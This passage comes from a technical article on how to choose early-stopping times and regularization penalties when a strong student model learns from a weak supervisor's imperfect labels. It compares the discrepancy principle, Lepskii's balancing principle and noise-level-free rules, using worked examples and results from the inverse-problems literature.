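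Above the threshold, fitting the random labels eventually distorts the rule, so the test error is lowest at some finite time. Below it, the test error falls until the model has fitted every label, but the final model is worse than one with a better balance between the two parts. At the threshold, fitting every label gives the lowest test error that any kernel in the family reaches at any stopping time.

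Even when early stopping helps, the gain may be small. For a kernel with a/b = 0.73, it starts to help when more than 26% of labels are random, and the gains that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot are only a few tenths of a percentage point.

They also show that the best stopping time depends on the penalty. A ridge penalty of α has the same effect on the threshold as increasing b² by α. With a = 2, b = 1 and 20% random labels, early stopping helps when there is no penalty, but not at the best penalty, α = 4.8. The fully trained model with that penalty is slightly better than the best early-stopped model without one. A developer who changes the penalty after choosing a stopping time therefore has to choose the stopping time again.

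These results are about random errors. A network can memorize the label "dog" for one cat without changing its predictions for other cats. But a systematic error also applies to new inputs, and a student that matches its supervisor on every input has the supervisor's accuracy, whatever its architecture.

For example, suppose 10% of the images in a cat-and-dog dataset show white cats, and a supervisor labels every white cat a dog, so 10% of its labels are wrong. Labeling a random 20% of the images by coin flip would produce about the same error rate. A large network might fit those random labels and still recognize nearly all new cats. But if it learns the supervisor's rule, it will misclassify every new white cat.

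A student can fit all the training labels without matching the supervisor on every input. In the simulation with 2,000 weak labels, the student fitted the supervisor's mistakes in the training set but copied fewer of its mistakes on new images.

The best setting depends on how quickly the student learns the supervisor's errors compared with the target, so no fixed number of epochs or penalty size is right in general. In the two-component example, the student learned the truth at rate 1 and the error at rate 0.1, and the best stopping time was 2.7, with a clean risk of 0.0185. Changing the error's rate changes the best time, even if the supervisor is equally accurate. At rate 0.01, the best time would be 4.6 and the clean risk 0.0006. At rate 10, the student would copy most of the error before it had learned much of the truth. Stopping early would then only make it miss more of the truth,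 so the best choice would be to train forever, with a clean risk of 0.25, the same as the supervisor's.

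## Is it enough to know how often the supervisor is wrong?

A developer with only weak labels can't observe how quickly the student learns the truth or the supervisor's errors. The discrepancy principle, a rule from inverse problems, requires only one fact about the supervisor, the size of its error, δ. In classification, δ corresponds roughly to how often the supervisor is wrong.

### How the discrepancy principle works

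The rule uses the misfit, which is the root-mean-square distance between the student's predictions and the weak labels. Training reduces the misfit, and the developer has to decide when it is small enough. The steps are:

1. Obtain a value for δ.
2. Choose a factor τ, equal to 1 or slightly larger.
3. Measure the misfit regularly during training.
4. Stop the first time the misfit is no larger than τδ.

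For a ridge penalty, the developer starts with a large α and lowers it in steps until the misfit falls to τδ.

Clason credits the principle to Morozov and gives the reasoning behind it. A student that had learned the truth exactly would still have a misfit of δ, because the labels differ from the truth by that much, so there is no reason to aim for a smaller misfit. A student whose misfit is below δ fits the labels better than the truth does, which is possible only if it shares some of the supervisor's errors. This follows from the identity for the weak validation loss, where a loss below E[e²] requires a positive overlap between the student's errors and the supervisor's. A misfit above δ is less informative, since the student may have learned some errors while still missing some of the truth.

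In the two-component example, the supervisor's mean squared error is δ² = 0.25. With τ = 1, the rule stops training at about t = 1.4, when the squared misfit has fallen to 0.25. The clean risk is then 0.065, about a quarter of the supervisor's. The lowest clean risk is 0.0185, at t = 2.7, so the rule stops too early here but still does far better than training until the weak validation loss levels off.

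The clean risk depends on the choice of τ. It is 0.106 with τ = 1.1 but 0.34 with τ = 1.5, which is worse than the supervisor's. Clason's proofs require τ to be above 1, and he recommends keeping it below 2 for gradient descent. While the misfit is above 2δ, every step brings the weights closer to the true ones, so stopping there would be too early.

For gradient flow, a similar calculation gives δ instead of 2δ. Let m be the misfit, r = g − s_t the part of the labels not yet fitted, and W the squared distance between the student's weights and the true weights. For a linear model,

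dW/dt = 2E[(s_t − f)r] = 2E[er] − 2E[r²] ≤ 2m(δ − m).

The right side is negative while m is above δ. So if δ is correct, the rule never stops too late for recovering the true weights. This holds for every error e of size δ, because the calculation assumes nothing else about e.

### What the guarantee covers

Clason also proves how accurate the result is. The proof needs a source condition, which limits how much of the truth can lie in components that the student learns slowly. In a linear model, the true weight in a component with rate λ must equal λ^(ν/2) · v, where the squares of the numbers v sum to at most ρ². A larger ν means that more of the truth lies in the fast components. The discrepancy principle then gives

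error in the weights ≤ C · δ^(ν/(ν+1)) · ρ^(1/(ν+1)),

where C does not depend on the particular errors in the labels. If ν = 1, making δ a hundred times smaller makes the bound ten times smaller. If ν = 3, it makes the bound about 32 times smaller. No rule can achieve a better exponent in the worst case, and the developer does not have to know ν or ρ to use this one.

The result holds for gradient descent at every positive ν. For ridge, the discrepancy principle reaches the best exponent only up to ν = 1. A ridge penalty chosen using ν and ρ can do better on smoother problems, with an error proportional to δ^(2/3) at ν = 2, but the principle does not guarantee that rate.

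The errors can be random, systematic, or chosen by an adversary, as long as their total size is at most δ. This requirement is much weaker than those of ordinary validation and the corrections in earlier sections.

However, the theorem describes what happens as δ shrinks, whereas a developer has one supervisor with a fixed δ, so the theorem doesn't imply that the student will beat that supervisor. It also concerns the weights, and most developers care about predictions. Hucker and Reiß (2024) note in *Early stopping for conjugate gradients in statistical inverse problems* that with a fixed error of size δ, a model that fits the labels completely already has a squared prediction error of δ². In weak-to-strong training, that model is a copy of the supervisor.

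For predictions, the stopping condition alone gives a weaker bound than copying the labels does. The student is within τδ of the labels, and the labels are within δ of the truth, so the student's root-mean-square error is at most (1 + τ)δ. With τ = 1, its clean risk could be up to four times the supervisor's.

We can calculate the clean risk at the stopping time more exactly. With τ = 1, the weak loss equals E[e²] when training stops, so these two terms cancel in the identity and leave

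clean risk at the stop = 2E[(s_t − f)e].

The right side is twice the overlap. If the truth and the supervisor's error lie in separate components, this equals 2δ² times the share of the error that the student has learned (averaged over the error's components, weighted by squared size). The student therefore beats its supervisor only if it has learned less than half of the error when the rule stops. In the main example it has learned 13%, which gives the clean risk of 0.065. If the student learns truth and error at the same rate, the rule stops at t = 0.8, when it has learned 55% of each. The clean risk is then 0.276, slightly worse than the supervisor's 0.25, even though δ is correct.

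Knowing δ does resolve one ambiguity from the earlier example. If the second component were true rather than an error, the labels would look the same, but δ would be zero, so the rule would correctly let training continue.

But the developer cannot tell from δ which part of the labels is wrong. Suppose the labels are still (1, 0.5), but the truth is (0.5, 0.5). The supervisor's mean squared error is still 0.25, but the error is now in the component the student learns quickly. The developer sees the same labels and the same misfit, so the rule again stops at t = 1.4, where the clean risk is now 0.253 instead of 0.065.

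This second case also shows why a guarantee about weights may not be enough. Between t = 0.8 and t = 1.4, the student's weights move closer to the true ones, but the clean risk rises from 0.216 to 0.253. The weights are still improving on the slow component, where a given error has less effect on predictions.

### What happens if δ is wrong

The next table shows what the rule does in both cases for different values of δ² that the developer might assume. The true value is 0.25 throughout, and τ = 1.

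| Assumed δ² | Stopping time | Clean risk if the error is learned slowly | Clean risk if the error is learned quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 9.2 | 0.090 | 0.290 |
| 0.10 | 4.6 | 0.034 | 0.340 |
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 0.019 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.065 | 0.253 |
| 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.281 | 0.221 |

Underestimating δ² makes training longer. When the student learns the error slowly, a moderate underestimate helps, because the correct value stops training too early. The estimate of 0.04 is too low and gives a clean risk of 0.09, while doubling the true value makes the student worse than its supervisor. When the student learns the error quickly, doubling δ² gives the best result in the table, and every underestimate makes the result worse. So a developer who is unsure of δ can't rely on either a low or a high estimate to be safe.

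### Stronger results for random errors

The discrepancy principle can improve predictions much more when the errors are random, because independent errors partly cancel. Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß (2017), in *Optimal adaptation for early stopping in statistical inverse problems*, studied data with D components, each containing independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². The expected sum of squared noise is Dσ², so they stop when the sum of squared misfits falls to about that value, with no need for τ above 1. A model that fits the data exactly has an expected squared prediction error of Dσ², and stopping early can greatly reduce this error.

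The total noise typically varies between datasets by about √(2D) · σ². With D = 10,000 components, it is about 10,000σ², give or take 141σ². A remaining signal much smaller than this variation is undetectable from the misfit. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the rule's prediction error is at most a constant times the error at a well-balanced stopping time, plus a term of order √D · σ². Ignoring constants, the extra term here is 100σ², which is small compared with a best achievable error of 1,000σ² but much larger than one of 20σ².

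Earlier work by the same researchers showed that, for one regularization method, no early stopping rule can avoid such an extra term when the best achievable error is very small, so the term is not just a weakness of the proof. The discrepancy principle is therefore better suited to hard problems, which need many components, than to easy ones. Its advantage is that it takes less computation, since training can end as soon as the misfit reaches the threshold, while cross-validation and the balancing principle first compute solutions up to some maximum training time and then compare them.

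The threshold also has to be accurate. Blanchard and colleagues allow it to be wrong by an amount of order √D · σ², which is about 1% of the total noise when D is 10,000. Hucker and Reiß made the cost of a larger mistake explicit for conjugate gradients, a faster alternative to gradient descent that reduces the misfit as much as possible at each step. With Gaussian noise and a threshold of κ, their bound is

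expected prediction error ≤ C · (best error bound along the path + √D · σ² + |κ − Dσ²|).

In the example, if the developer's value for σ² is 10% too high or too low, the last term is 1,000σ², ten times the term for random variation.

Celisse and Wahl (2020), in *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms*, extended these ideas to kernel methods. They found that the plain rule adapts well to hard targets, which are too irregular to belong to the kernel's class of functions. For smoother targets, they used a smoothed discrepancy principle, which gives less weight to components with little signal so that their noise has less effect on the stopping time. As a crude illustration, counting only the 100 strongest of the 10,000 components would reduce the typical variation in the noise from 141σ² to 14σ².

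Another modification applies the rule to only the first m components, repeats this for every m, and keeps the least regularized solution. Jahn (2021) proved in *Optimal Convergence of the Discrepancy Principle for polynomially and exponentially ill-posed Operators* that this reaches the best possible rates with high probability, even when the measurement process damps the components exponentially. The noise must be uncorrelated between components and have the same known variance in each, but it doesn't have to be Gaussian.

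These stronger results do not carry over to a supervisor's systematic errors. Blanchard and colleagues assume independent Gaussian noise, as do Hucker and Reiß for the bound above. Celisse and Wahl assume independent examples whose label noise averages zero at every input and has a known variance. Under weak supervision, the average label at an input is g, so their theorems describe how well the student recovers g. If the supervisor always gives the same answer to the same question, the noise around g is zero, and so is the correct threshold for recovering g. With that threshold, the student trains until it copies the supervisor.

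A developer can still set the threshold to the supervisor's total error, but then only the weaker guarantee for arbitrary errors applies. Smoothing also becomes unreliable. When noise is evenly spread, the strongest 1% of components contain about 1% of it, so the threshold is easy to adjust. But a systematic error could lie almost entirely in those components, and the developer could not tell this from δ alone.

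### Estimating δ by asking again

In some applications, people can estimate the noise level by repeating the measurement. Bakushinskii's theorem, which a later section explains, rules out a method that always works from one noisy measurement without a known noise level. Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2018), in *Beyond the Bakushinkii veto*, showed how several measurements get around this. They average n measurements Y₁, …, Yₙ and estimate the error of the average Ȳ from their spread:

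δ_est = √(Σᵢ ‖Yᵢ − Ȳ‖² / (n − 1)) / √n.

Harrach and colleagues then apply the discrepancy principle to the average, with δ_est as the noise level. They prove that the result converges in probability to the true solution as n grows, for any noise distribution with finite variance. Averaging is common in practice. They mention that the first image of a black hole used averages of up to a billion samples.

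Convergence in probability allows rare failures with very large errors. Harrach and colleagues constructed an example in which the developer sets δ_est to 1/√n and occasionally underestimates the noise severely. Each additional measurement makes this event less likely by a factor of less than ten, but multiplies the squared error when it happens by nearly a hundred, so the average squared error does not converge to zero. They suggest an optional emergency stop, which prevents the regularization from falling below a fixed limit.

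The method requires independent measurements that are correct on average. Repeated answers from one weak supervisor aren't correct on average, because their average is g. Suppose the supervisor's systematic error has a mean square of 0.25 and its random error has a variance of 0.09. If the developer asks every question nine times and averages the answers, the true δ² is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. The spread of the answers reflects only the random error, so the estimate of δ² is 0.01. Asking a hundred times lowers the estimate to 0.0009, but the true value is still 0.2509. The developer would become more confident in the labels and train for longer, even though the systematic error hadn't changed.

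A developer can find a lower limit on two supervisors' average error rate by asking them the same questions. If they disagree on 20% of yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. But if both are also wrong on another 15% of the questions, their average error rate is 25%, and a developer who used 10% would set the threshold much too low.

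A developer could also infer the error rate from a supervisor that gives well-calibrated probabilities. If the supervisor's average confidence in its answers is 80%, it is wrong on 20% of them. But the developer needs clean labels to check that the probabilities are calibrated on the task in question. The developer could also use a small clean sample to measure the error rate directly, as a later section discusses. If people can only check the easier questions, however, the measured rate will probably be too low for the harder ones.

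### Counting disagreements

For classification, a natural version of the discrepancy principle is to stop training when the student disagrees with the supervisor on held-out inputs as often as the supervisor is wrong. If the supervisor is wrong 30% of the time, training stops when disagreement falls to 30%. The developer needs no clean labels during training, but does need to know the supervisor's error rate.

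On a yes-or-no task, the earlier formula for disagreement shows what this achieves. Setting P(disagree) equal to P(supervisor wrong) gives

P(student wrong) = 2P(both wrong).

At the stopping time, the supervisor is therefore wrong on exactly half of the student's mistakes. The student is then more accurate than its supervisor only if it shares fewer than half of the supervisor's errors, as in the two-component example.

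The early checkpoint in the accuracy example above meets the stopping condition because it disagreed with the supervisor on 30% of inputs, the same as the supervisor's error rate. The rule would keep this checkpoint, which has a true accuracy of 80%, instead of the later one, which has 75%. But a checkpoint that is wrong on 36% of inputs, including 18% where the supervisor is also wrong, would disagree with the supervisor on 30% of inputs too. The rule would then select a checkpoint with 64% accuracy, which is worse than the supervisor's 70%, because the disagreement rate can't distinguish it from the one with 80%.

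Held-out inputs matter here if some of the supervisor's errors are random. The original discrepancy principle measures misfit on the training data, where memorizing random errors also reduces it. If the supervisor had a 30% error rate and the student's mistakes on held-out inputs were independent of the supervisor's, their disagreement rate would be 30% plus 0.4 times the student's error rate. It would approach 30% only as the student became perfect, so the rule would never end training. An ordinary patience setting could then serve as a second stopping condition, since weak validation is reliable when errors are independent.

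Weak labels are easy to collect, so sampling error in the disagreement rate can be reduced by labeling more held-out inputs. With 1,000 inputs, a measured disagreement of 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.5 points. The supervisor's error rate is much harder to estimate. If the developer in the example believed it was 11%, the rule would keep the later, less accurate checkpoint.

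The results of Burns and colleagues give some reason to think the rule would change the choice of checkpoint. In many cases, their students agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which puts them below the threshold. If those students began training above it, the rule would have stopped them earlier, which could help where true accuracy peaked early. The published comparison of stopping methods doesn't show whether the threshold would have fallen near the peak.

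The theorems cover linear and kernel methods with squared loss, which describe fine-tuning only roughly, so they do not settle this question for language models. Disagreement may also fluctuate during fine-tuning, so it could first fall to the threshold by chance. And a capable pretrained student might disagree with its supervisor less often than the threshold before training on the weak labels begins. The rule would then stop training immediately, although some training might still teach the student what the task requires.

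## Can comparing models along the training path locate the best one?

Lepskii's balancing principle (1990) compares checkpoints with each other, whereas the discrepancy principle compares each checkpoint with the weak labels. Two checkpoints from the same run can differ because the later one has learned more of the truth or because it has learned more of the supervisor's errors. If the developer knows how much error the later one could have learned, a much larger difference must include some truth, so the extra training was worthwhile. A smaller difference could be error alone, so it gives the developer no reason to prefer the later checkpoint.

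### The rule

1. Train a series of models from the most to the least regularized. For early stopping, one training run with saved checkpoints is enough.
2. Give each checkpoint a bound Ψ(t), the most label error that the student can have absorbed by time t. It grows during training.
3. Choose a constant κ.
4. Measure the distance between every pair of checkpoints, which is the root-mean-square difference between their predictions on the same inputs.
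5. Keep the earliest checkpoint whose distance from every later checkpoint t′ is at most κΨ(t′).

The last checkpoint always qualifies because no later checkpoint exists to compare it with. The comparisons need no labels and little computation. Twenty checkpoints make 190 pairs, and the developer only has to store each checkpoint's predictions. For a ridge penalty, the developer compares models trained at decreasing values of α in the same way.

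### Why the choice is close to the best trade-off

Let A(t) measure how much of the truth the student is still missing at time t, so that the student's root-mean-square error is at most A(t) + Ψ(t). A falls during training and Ψ rises. The developer knows Ψ but not A, which depends on how much of the target lies in components the student learns slowly. Let t* be the earliest checkpoint at which A is no larger than Ψ, assuming training runs long enough to reach one. *Lepskiĭ Principle in Supervised Learning* (Blanchard, Mathé and Mücke, 2019) gives a short proof for κ = 4, which has three steps in this notation.

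- The checkpoint t* passes the test. From t* onwards A stays below Ψ, so s_t* is within 2Ψ(t*) of the truth and any later checkpoint is within 2Ψ(t′). The distance between them is therefore at most 2Ψ(t*) + 2Ψ(t′), which is no more than 4Ψ(t′).
- The rule keeps the earliest checkpoint that passes, so its choice is t* or something earlier. That choice also passed the test against t*, so it is within 4Ψ(t*) of s_t* and within 6Ψ(t*) of the truth.
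- No other checkpoint has a much better trade-off. After t*, Ψ alone is at least Ψ(t*). Before t*, A is larger than Ψ was at the checkpoint just before t*. If Ψ grows by at most a factor q between neighbouring checkpoints, that is at least Ψ(t*)/q.

Together these give

error of the chosen checkpoint ≤ 6q · min over t of [A(t) + Ψ(t)].

The rule doesn't use A, so the developer doesn't have to know how smooth the target is. The proof doesn't assume that the label errors are random, so it also covers systematic errors, as long as Ψ is an upper limit on what the student has absorbed. However, a factor of 6 in root-mean-square error is a factor of 36 in clean risk, so the guarantee still allows a bad choice.

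### The two-component example

In the main example, the student learns the truth at rate 1 and an error of size 0.5 at rate 0.1. A developer who knows only the size of the error has to allow for the student learning the error at the fastest rate, which gives the bound Ψ(t) = 0.5(1 − exp(−t)). A developer who also knows the student learns the error slowly can use the tighter bound 0.5(1 − exp(−0.1t)). The table shows the rule's choices when checkpoints are closely spaced and training runs for a long time.

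| Bound Ψ(t) | κ | Stopping time | Clean risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5(1 − exp(−t)) | 1 | 1.4 | 0.065 |
| 0.5(1 − exp(−t)) | 4 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.5(1 − exp(−0.1t)) | 1 | 1.8 | 0.033 |
| 0.5(1 − exp(−0.1t)) | 4 | 0.7 | 0.24 |

With the worst-case bound and κ = 1, the rule stops where the discrepancy principle does. The comparison with the fully trained student determines this stopping point. That student reproduces the labels exactly, and its bound equals the noise level, δ = 0.5. The sharper bound allows less difference between checkpoints, so training continues longer and the clean risk halves, but it is still almost twice the lowest possible value of 0.0185.

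The constant from the proof, κ = 4, works badly here. The rule keeps the untrained model under the worst-case bound, and under the sharper bound it produces a student barely better than its supervisor, whose clean risk is 0.25. This is consistent with the theorem. Under the sharper bound, A and Ψ cross near t = 2.3, where Ψ is about 0.10, so the theorem guarantees only a root-mean-square error below 0.61, while copying the supervisor would give 0.5.

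The sharper bound is also risky if the developer misjudges how fast the student learns the error. Suppose, as in the earlier variation, that the labels are still (1, 0.5) but the truth is (0.5, 0.5), so the error lies in the component the student learns quickly. The checkpoints and the distances between them are the same as before, so the rule still stops at t = 1.8. The clean risk there is now 0.288 instead of 0.033, and it is higher than the supervisor's.

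For a classifier, the developer can measure distance as the share of inputs on which two checkpoints give different answers, and the same proof applies. But if the supervisor is wrong on 30% of inputs and the developer knows nothing else about its errors, then with κ = 4 the tolerance would be 120% of inputs, so every checkpoint would pass and the rule would keep the first one. Even if the supervisor were wrong on only 12.5% of inputs, the tolerance would be 50%, which is how often a coin flip disagrees with any yes-or-no classifier. The developer would have to use a smaller constant than the proof allows, or know much more about Ψ.

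### Where the bound comes from in learning theory

For random label errors, statistical theory supplies Ψ. Blanchard, Mathé and Mücke study kernel methods with spectral filters, including ridge regression and gradient descent. Their bound depends on the effective dimension, the same sum of spectral filters that generalized cross-validation uses, which is roughly the number of components that a penalty of α lets in:

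N(α) = Σ λ/(λ + α).

The theoretical version of N depends on the distribution of inputs, which is unknown, but the developer can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. When N is at least 1, the bound on the noise in the predictions is proportional to

(σ√N(α) + M/5) / √n,

where n is the number of training examples, σ measures the typical size of the label noise, and M limits how extreme it can be. For example, with 10,000 examples, σ = 1 and 100 effective components, the first term is 0.1. A smaller penalty lets in more components and therefore more noise.

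Blanchard, Mathé and Mücke also changed how the rule measures distance. Their squared distance is the mean squared difference in predictions plus α′ times the squared difference in weights, where α′ is the smaller of the two penalties. They proved that a single penalty chosen this way is close to optimal both for predictions and for recovering the true weights. Ordinary validation doesn't guarantee this for the weights, because several penalties may predict equally well while only one recovers the weights accurately.

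The error shrinks with n at the best possible rate, apart from an extra factor of (log log n)³. This factor arises because the noise bound has to hold for every penalty in the grid at once, and a grid with constant ratios between neighbours has about log n penalties. The factor grows very slowly, but it is about 11 for 10,000 examples and 18 for a million.

The constants are a bigger obstacle. For ridge regression with a million examples, penalties spaced by factors of two, and a 5% chance of failure, the version of the rule that Blanchard, Mathé and Mücke analyse tolerates differences of about 2,000 times the estimated noise bound. With fewer than about 24,000 examples, its conditions exclude every penalty in the grid. The theorem describes how the error shrinks as data grows, but its constants are unsuitable for choosing a setting.

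Mücke (2018), in *Adaptivity for Regularized Kernel Methods by Lepskii's Principle*, had already shown that a rule based on the prediction part of the distance gives a near-optimal choice for the weights as well, again up to powers of log log n. Her version uses all the data for training, with no validation set. She explicitly assumes that the label errors average zero at every input. Both this paper and her 2019 paper with co-authors also assume that the size of the noise is known.

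### Constants in practice, and a faster version

Earlier proofs for the balancing principle under random noise make the tolerance grow as the noise level falls, which loses a logarithmic factor in accuracy. Bauer (2010) notes in *Applying Lepskij-Balancing in Practice* that this loss does not appear in practice, and explains why with a model in which the truth and the noise both have Gaussian components whose typical sizes follow power laws. In that model, a modified version of the rule works with a fixed tolerance of four times the noise bound. Its expected squared error is at most a constant times that of the best fixed setting, and in large numerical experiments the constant was at most about 2.

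Bauer's fast balancing modification compares each model only with the next k less regularized ones and stops at the first model that agrees with them. Training can therefore end shortly after the selected checkpoint, almost as early as with the discrepancy principle. In *Parameter Choice by Fast Balancing* (2010), Bauer extended the method from spectral cut-off (which keeps the strongest components whole and drops the rest) to ridge penalties. He reports that fast balancing's results were almost indistinguishable from those of the original rule. The proofs for random noise use k = 1, but he found that slightly larger values worked better.

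Fast balancing can fail if learning stalls for a while and then resumes. Let w₁ be the factor by which the missing truth shrinks from one model to the next, and w₂ the factor by which the noise bound grows. For errors of any kind with a known maximum size, Bauer's guarantee with k = 1 is

error ≤ 3.5 · w₂/(1 − w₁) · (missing truth + noise bound at the balance point).

The factor in front is 10.5 if w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1.5, but 105 if the missing truth shrinks by only 5% per step (w₁ = 0.95). Bauer therefore recommends the fast version unless the components of the solution may have large gaps between them.

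A student that learns an easy part of a task long before a hard part has such a gap. Suppose the truth is (1, 0.5), the student learns the two components at rates 1 and 0.001, and the developer saves checkpoints at t = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With a tolerance of 0.05 throughout, fast balancing stops at t = 4 because the student barely changes between t = 4 and t = 8. The clean risk is then about 0.25, since the student has learned almost none of the second component. The original rule also compares the t = 4 checkpoint with much later ones, which are almost 0.5 away, so it continues to t = 4,096.

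### Comparison with the discrepancy principle

*A Probabilistic Oracle Inequality and Quantification of Uncertainty* (Jahn, 2022) compares the balancing principle with Jahn's modified discrepancy principle, which applies the misfit test to the first m components for every m. It proves that the two rules make the same choice when the data are noisy measurements of the target itself, the method is spectral cut-off, and the constants are equal. In that setting, the distance between a model with k components and a larger one with m components is the misfit that the smaller model leaves in components k + 1 to m, so both rules test the same quantity.

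A fixed κ can fail when the task is to recover a cause from its effects. The balancing principle then compares the recovered causes, and recovering components that the measurement process has damped also magnifies their noise. The noise in the last component alone can outweigh all the earlier components combined. Jahn constructed a case in which the damping is exponential, the true cause is zero, and κ is fixed. The rule's error is then at least 1 with some fixed probability, however small the noise level becomes. For the method to converge on problems of this kind, κ must therefore depend on the noise level.

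The counterexample matters less in practice than in theory. The probability in Jahn's argument is about 0.3% for κ = 1.1, but less than 1 in 10²⁶ for κ = 4, the value he used in his simulations. The table shows the average error in the recovered cause for some of his test problems. The sequential rule applies the ordinary discrepancy test to all 5,000 components with τ = 1. The last column shows the error at the best cut-off for each dataset.

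| Problem and noise level | Balancing, κ = 4 | Modified discrepancy | Sequential discrepancy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips equation, 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 89,000 | 0.63 |
| Second derivative, 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Gravity, 10⁻⁶ | 0.039 | 0.043 | 3.8 billion | 0.025 |
| Backwards heat equation, 10⁻⁴ | 0.75 | 0.64 | 110 | 0.38 |

The balancing and modified discrepancy rules performed about equally well, with errors 1.2 to 2 times the best possible. The sequential rule stopped much too late in a substantial share of runs, and the magnified noise in those runs dominates its averages. A model used only to predict the labels would not have such large errors, because prediction doesn't require undoing any damping. Jahn found that balancing usually kept fewer components than ideal and suggests that κ = 4 was rather large, but smaller values were less stable.

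### Errors that the usual bounds leave out

Jahn, Bauer and the learning-theory papers show that comparing models can work well when the bound covers the noise. For a weak supervisor, the standard bounds cover only sampling variance, which is how much the student would change if the random label errors were drawn again. A supervisor that never changes its answers has no sampling variance, so the bound is zero and the rule trains until the student has copied the supervisor, as the discrepancy principle does with a threshold of zero.

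Bauer estimates the bound from two independent sets of measurements. He computes a solution from each set at every level of regularization and uses half the distance between the two solutions as the bound. He proved that fast balancing still works with this estimate, with a weaker constant, so the developer doesn't have to know the noise level. In weak-to-strong training, the developer could train two students on separate sets of weak labels from the same supervisor. But both students would learn the same systematic errors, which would cancel in the difference between them, so the estimated bound would not include those errors.

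For example, suppose the supervisor in the two-component example also makes small random errors, and the estimated bound is 0.1(1 − exp(−t)). With κ = 1, the rule stops at about t = 16, when the student has learned 80% of the systematic error and the clean risk is 0.16. If the developer collects more labels and the estimate falls to 0.03(1 − exp(−t)), training continues to t = 28 and the clean risk rises to 0.22. With κ = 4, the first estimate stops training at t = 2.5, when the clean risk is only 0.019. But this is luck, because four times 0.1 happens to be close to the size of the missing error. With the lower estimate, κ = 4 gives a clean risk of 0.14.

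Training the two students on labels from different supervisors would improve the estimate, but errors common to both supervisors would still cancel.

Comparing checkpoints also misses any error the student learns early, because every later checkpoint contains it and the distances between those checkpoints don't measure it. The rule can only account for such an error through Ψ, so the developer has to know about it from some other source. A useful bound requires the size of the error and an idea of how quickly the student learns it. The correction to the validation loss described earlier requires more information, because it also depends on whether the supervisor's values are too high or too low.

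### Choosing settings without labels from the target domain

Nobody appears to have tested the balancing principle on language models fine-tuned with weak labels. Its closest use in deep learning is in unsupervised domain adaptation, where a developer has labelled data from a source domain but only unlabelled data from the target domain. *Parameter Choice and Neuro-Symbolic Approaches for Deep Domain-Invariant Learning* (Dinu, 2024) gives the example of training a driving model on labelled simulations and then using it on real video. One common method adds a penalty to the training loss for the distance between the network's internal features on source and target inputs. The model may rely on features peculiar to the simulation if the penalty is too small, or lose information it needs for the task if the penalty is too large. The developer has no target labels for comparing penalties.

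Zellinger, Shepeleva and colleagues (2021), in *The balancing principle for parameter choice in distance-regularized domain adaptation*, treated the choice of regularization parameter as an inverse problem. Instead of balancing the truth a model misses against the noise it absorbs, they balanced its learning errors against the distance between the domains. Both quantities come from an upper bound on the error in the target domain, which they assume the developer has. This bound serves the same purpose as Ψ. The method works even if the source and target inputs do not overlap, and a comparison on benchmark datasets supported it.

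The idea has also helped with reweighting source examples to resemble the target domain. The weights are density ratios, which measure how much more common an input is in the target domain than in the source. *Adaptive learning of density ratios in RKHS* (Zellinger, Kindermann and Pereverzyev, 2023) develops a Lepskii-type rule for choosing the regularization when estimating these ratios. With this rule, the estimates converge at the same rate as if the true smoothness were known and used to choose the regularization.

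Another option is to combine the candidate models instead of choosing one. Dinu, Holzleitner and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation*, trained models with different settings of 11 adaptation methods and computed a weighted combination of them. They proved that, with enough data, this combination's error in the target domain is at most twice that of the best combination. They tested the method on text, images, brain recordings and data from body sensors and phones.

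These methods use correct source labels, which a developer with only a weak supervisor lacks. Their main uncertainty is how far the two domains differ. Unlabelled inputs provide some evidence about that, but none about where a supervisor is wrong. The methods would fit better if people could label easy questions correctly and the developer wanted a model for hard ones, with the easy questions as the source domain and the hard ones as the target. Even then, measuring the distance between inputs could not reveal a change in which answers are right, which Dinu lists as one of the ways domains can differ. The methods could therefore miss a habit that gives correct answers on easy questions and wrong ones on hard questions.

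## Can a rule work without clean labels or a known noise level?

The discrepancy and balancing principles both require knowing the size of the supervisor's error, which a developer can't measure without clean labels. A noise-level-free rule instead chooses the stopping time or penalty using only the weak labels and the models trained on them. Researchers on inverse problems call such rules "heuristic" because a theorem Bakushinskii published in 1985 shows that none of them can work for every possible error.

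### Bakushinskii's theorem

The theorem concerns problems where a tiny error in the data can cause a large error in the solution. It considers what happens as the noise level shrinks to zero, and requires the chosen solution to approach the true one whatever form the noise takes. On these problems, no rule that uses only the noisy data can meet that requirement. Clason gives a short proof by contradiction:

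1. Suppose such a rule exists, and apply it to exact data. Exact data also count as noisy data at every noise level, however small, so the rule must return exactly the true solution.
2. Take a true cause, and a sequence of other causes whose exact data get closer and closer to its own, although the causes themselves stay far away. Such a sequence exists because small changes in the data can have large effects on the solution.
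3. By step 1, the rule returns each of these other causes when given its data. But the same data are also slightly noisy data for the first cause, so the rule's answers should approach the first cause. They don't, so no such rule exists.

Suppose, as in the earlier slope example, that a measured curve is smooth except for a ripple 0.001 high, which changes the slope by up to 5. The correct slope includes that change only if the ripple is real and not measurement error. We could decide which it is if we knew whether the noise level δ was 0 or 0.001, but we can't decide from the curve alone.

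A developer who only wants predictions can easily avoid the theorem by having the student copy its supervisor. The student's error is then δ, so it shrinks to zero with the supervisor's. But a real supervisor's error has a fixed size, and the ambiguity behind the proof remains. In the two-component example, a rule that uses only the labels (1, 0.5) must choose the same student whether the truth is (1, 0.5) or (1, 0). The best compromise, (1, 0.25), has a clean risk of 0.0625 in either case.

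Knowing δ would not remove every ambiguity. Even if the developer knows that the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.25, the truth could be (1, 0) or (1, 1). Every student has a clean risk of at least 0.25 in one of those cases, so no rule can guarantee a student better than the supervisor without a further assumption about the error.

Clason points out two ways around the theorem. First, it doesn't cover problems with finitely many dimensions, although a rule's performance then depends on the number of dimensions. Second, the proof relies on noisy data that could also be the exact data from some other cause. Noisy data are seldom like this, because measurement often smooths out detail, as when a camera blurs an image, while random noise is jagged. Several popular rules do converge if such cases are excluded.

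### Five rules and their assumptions

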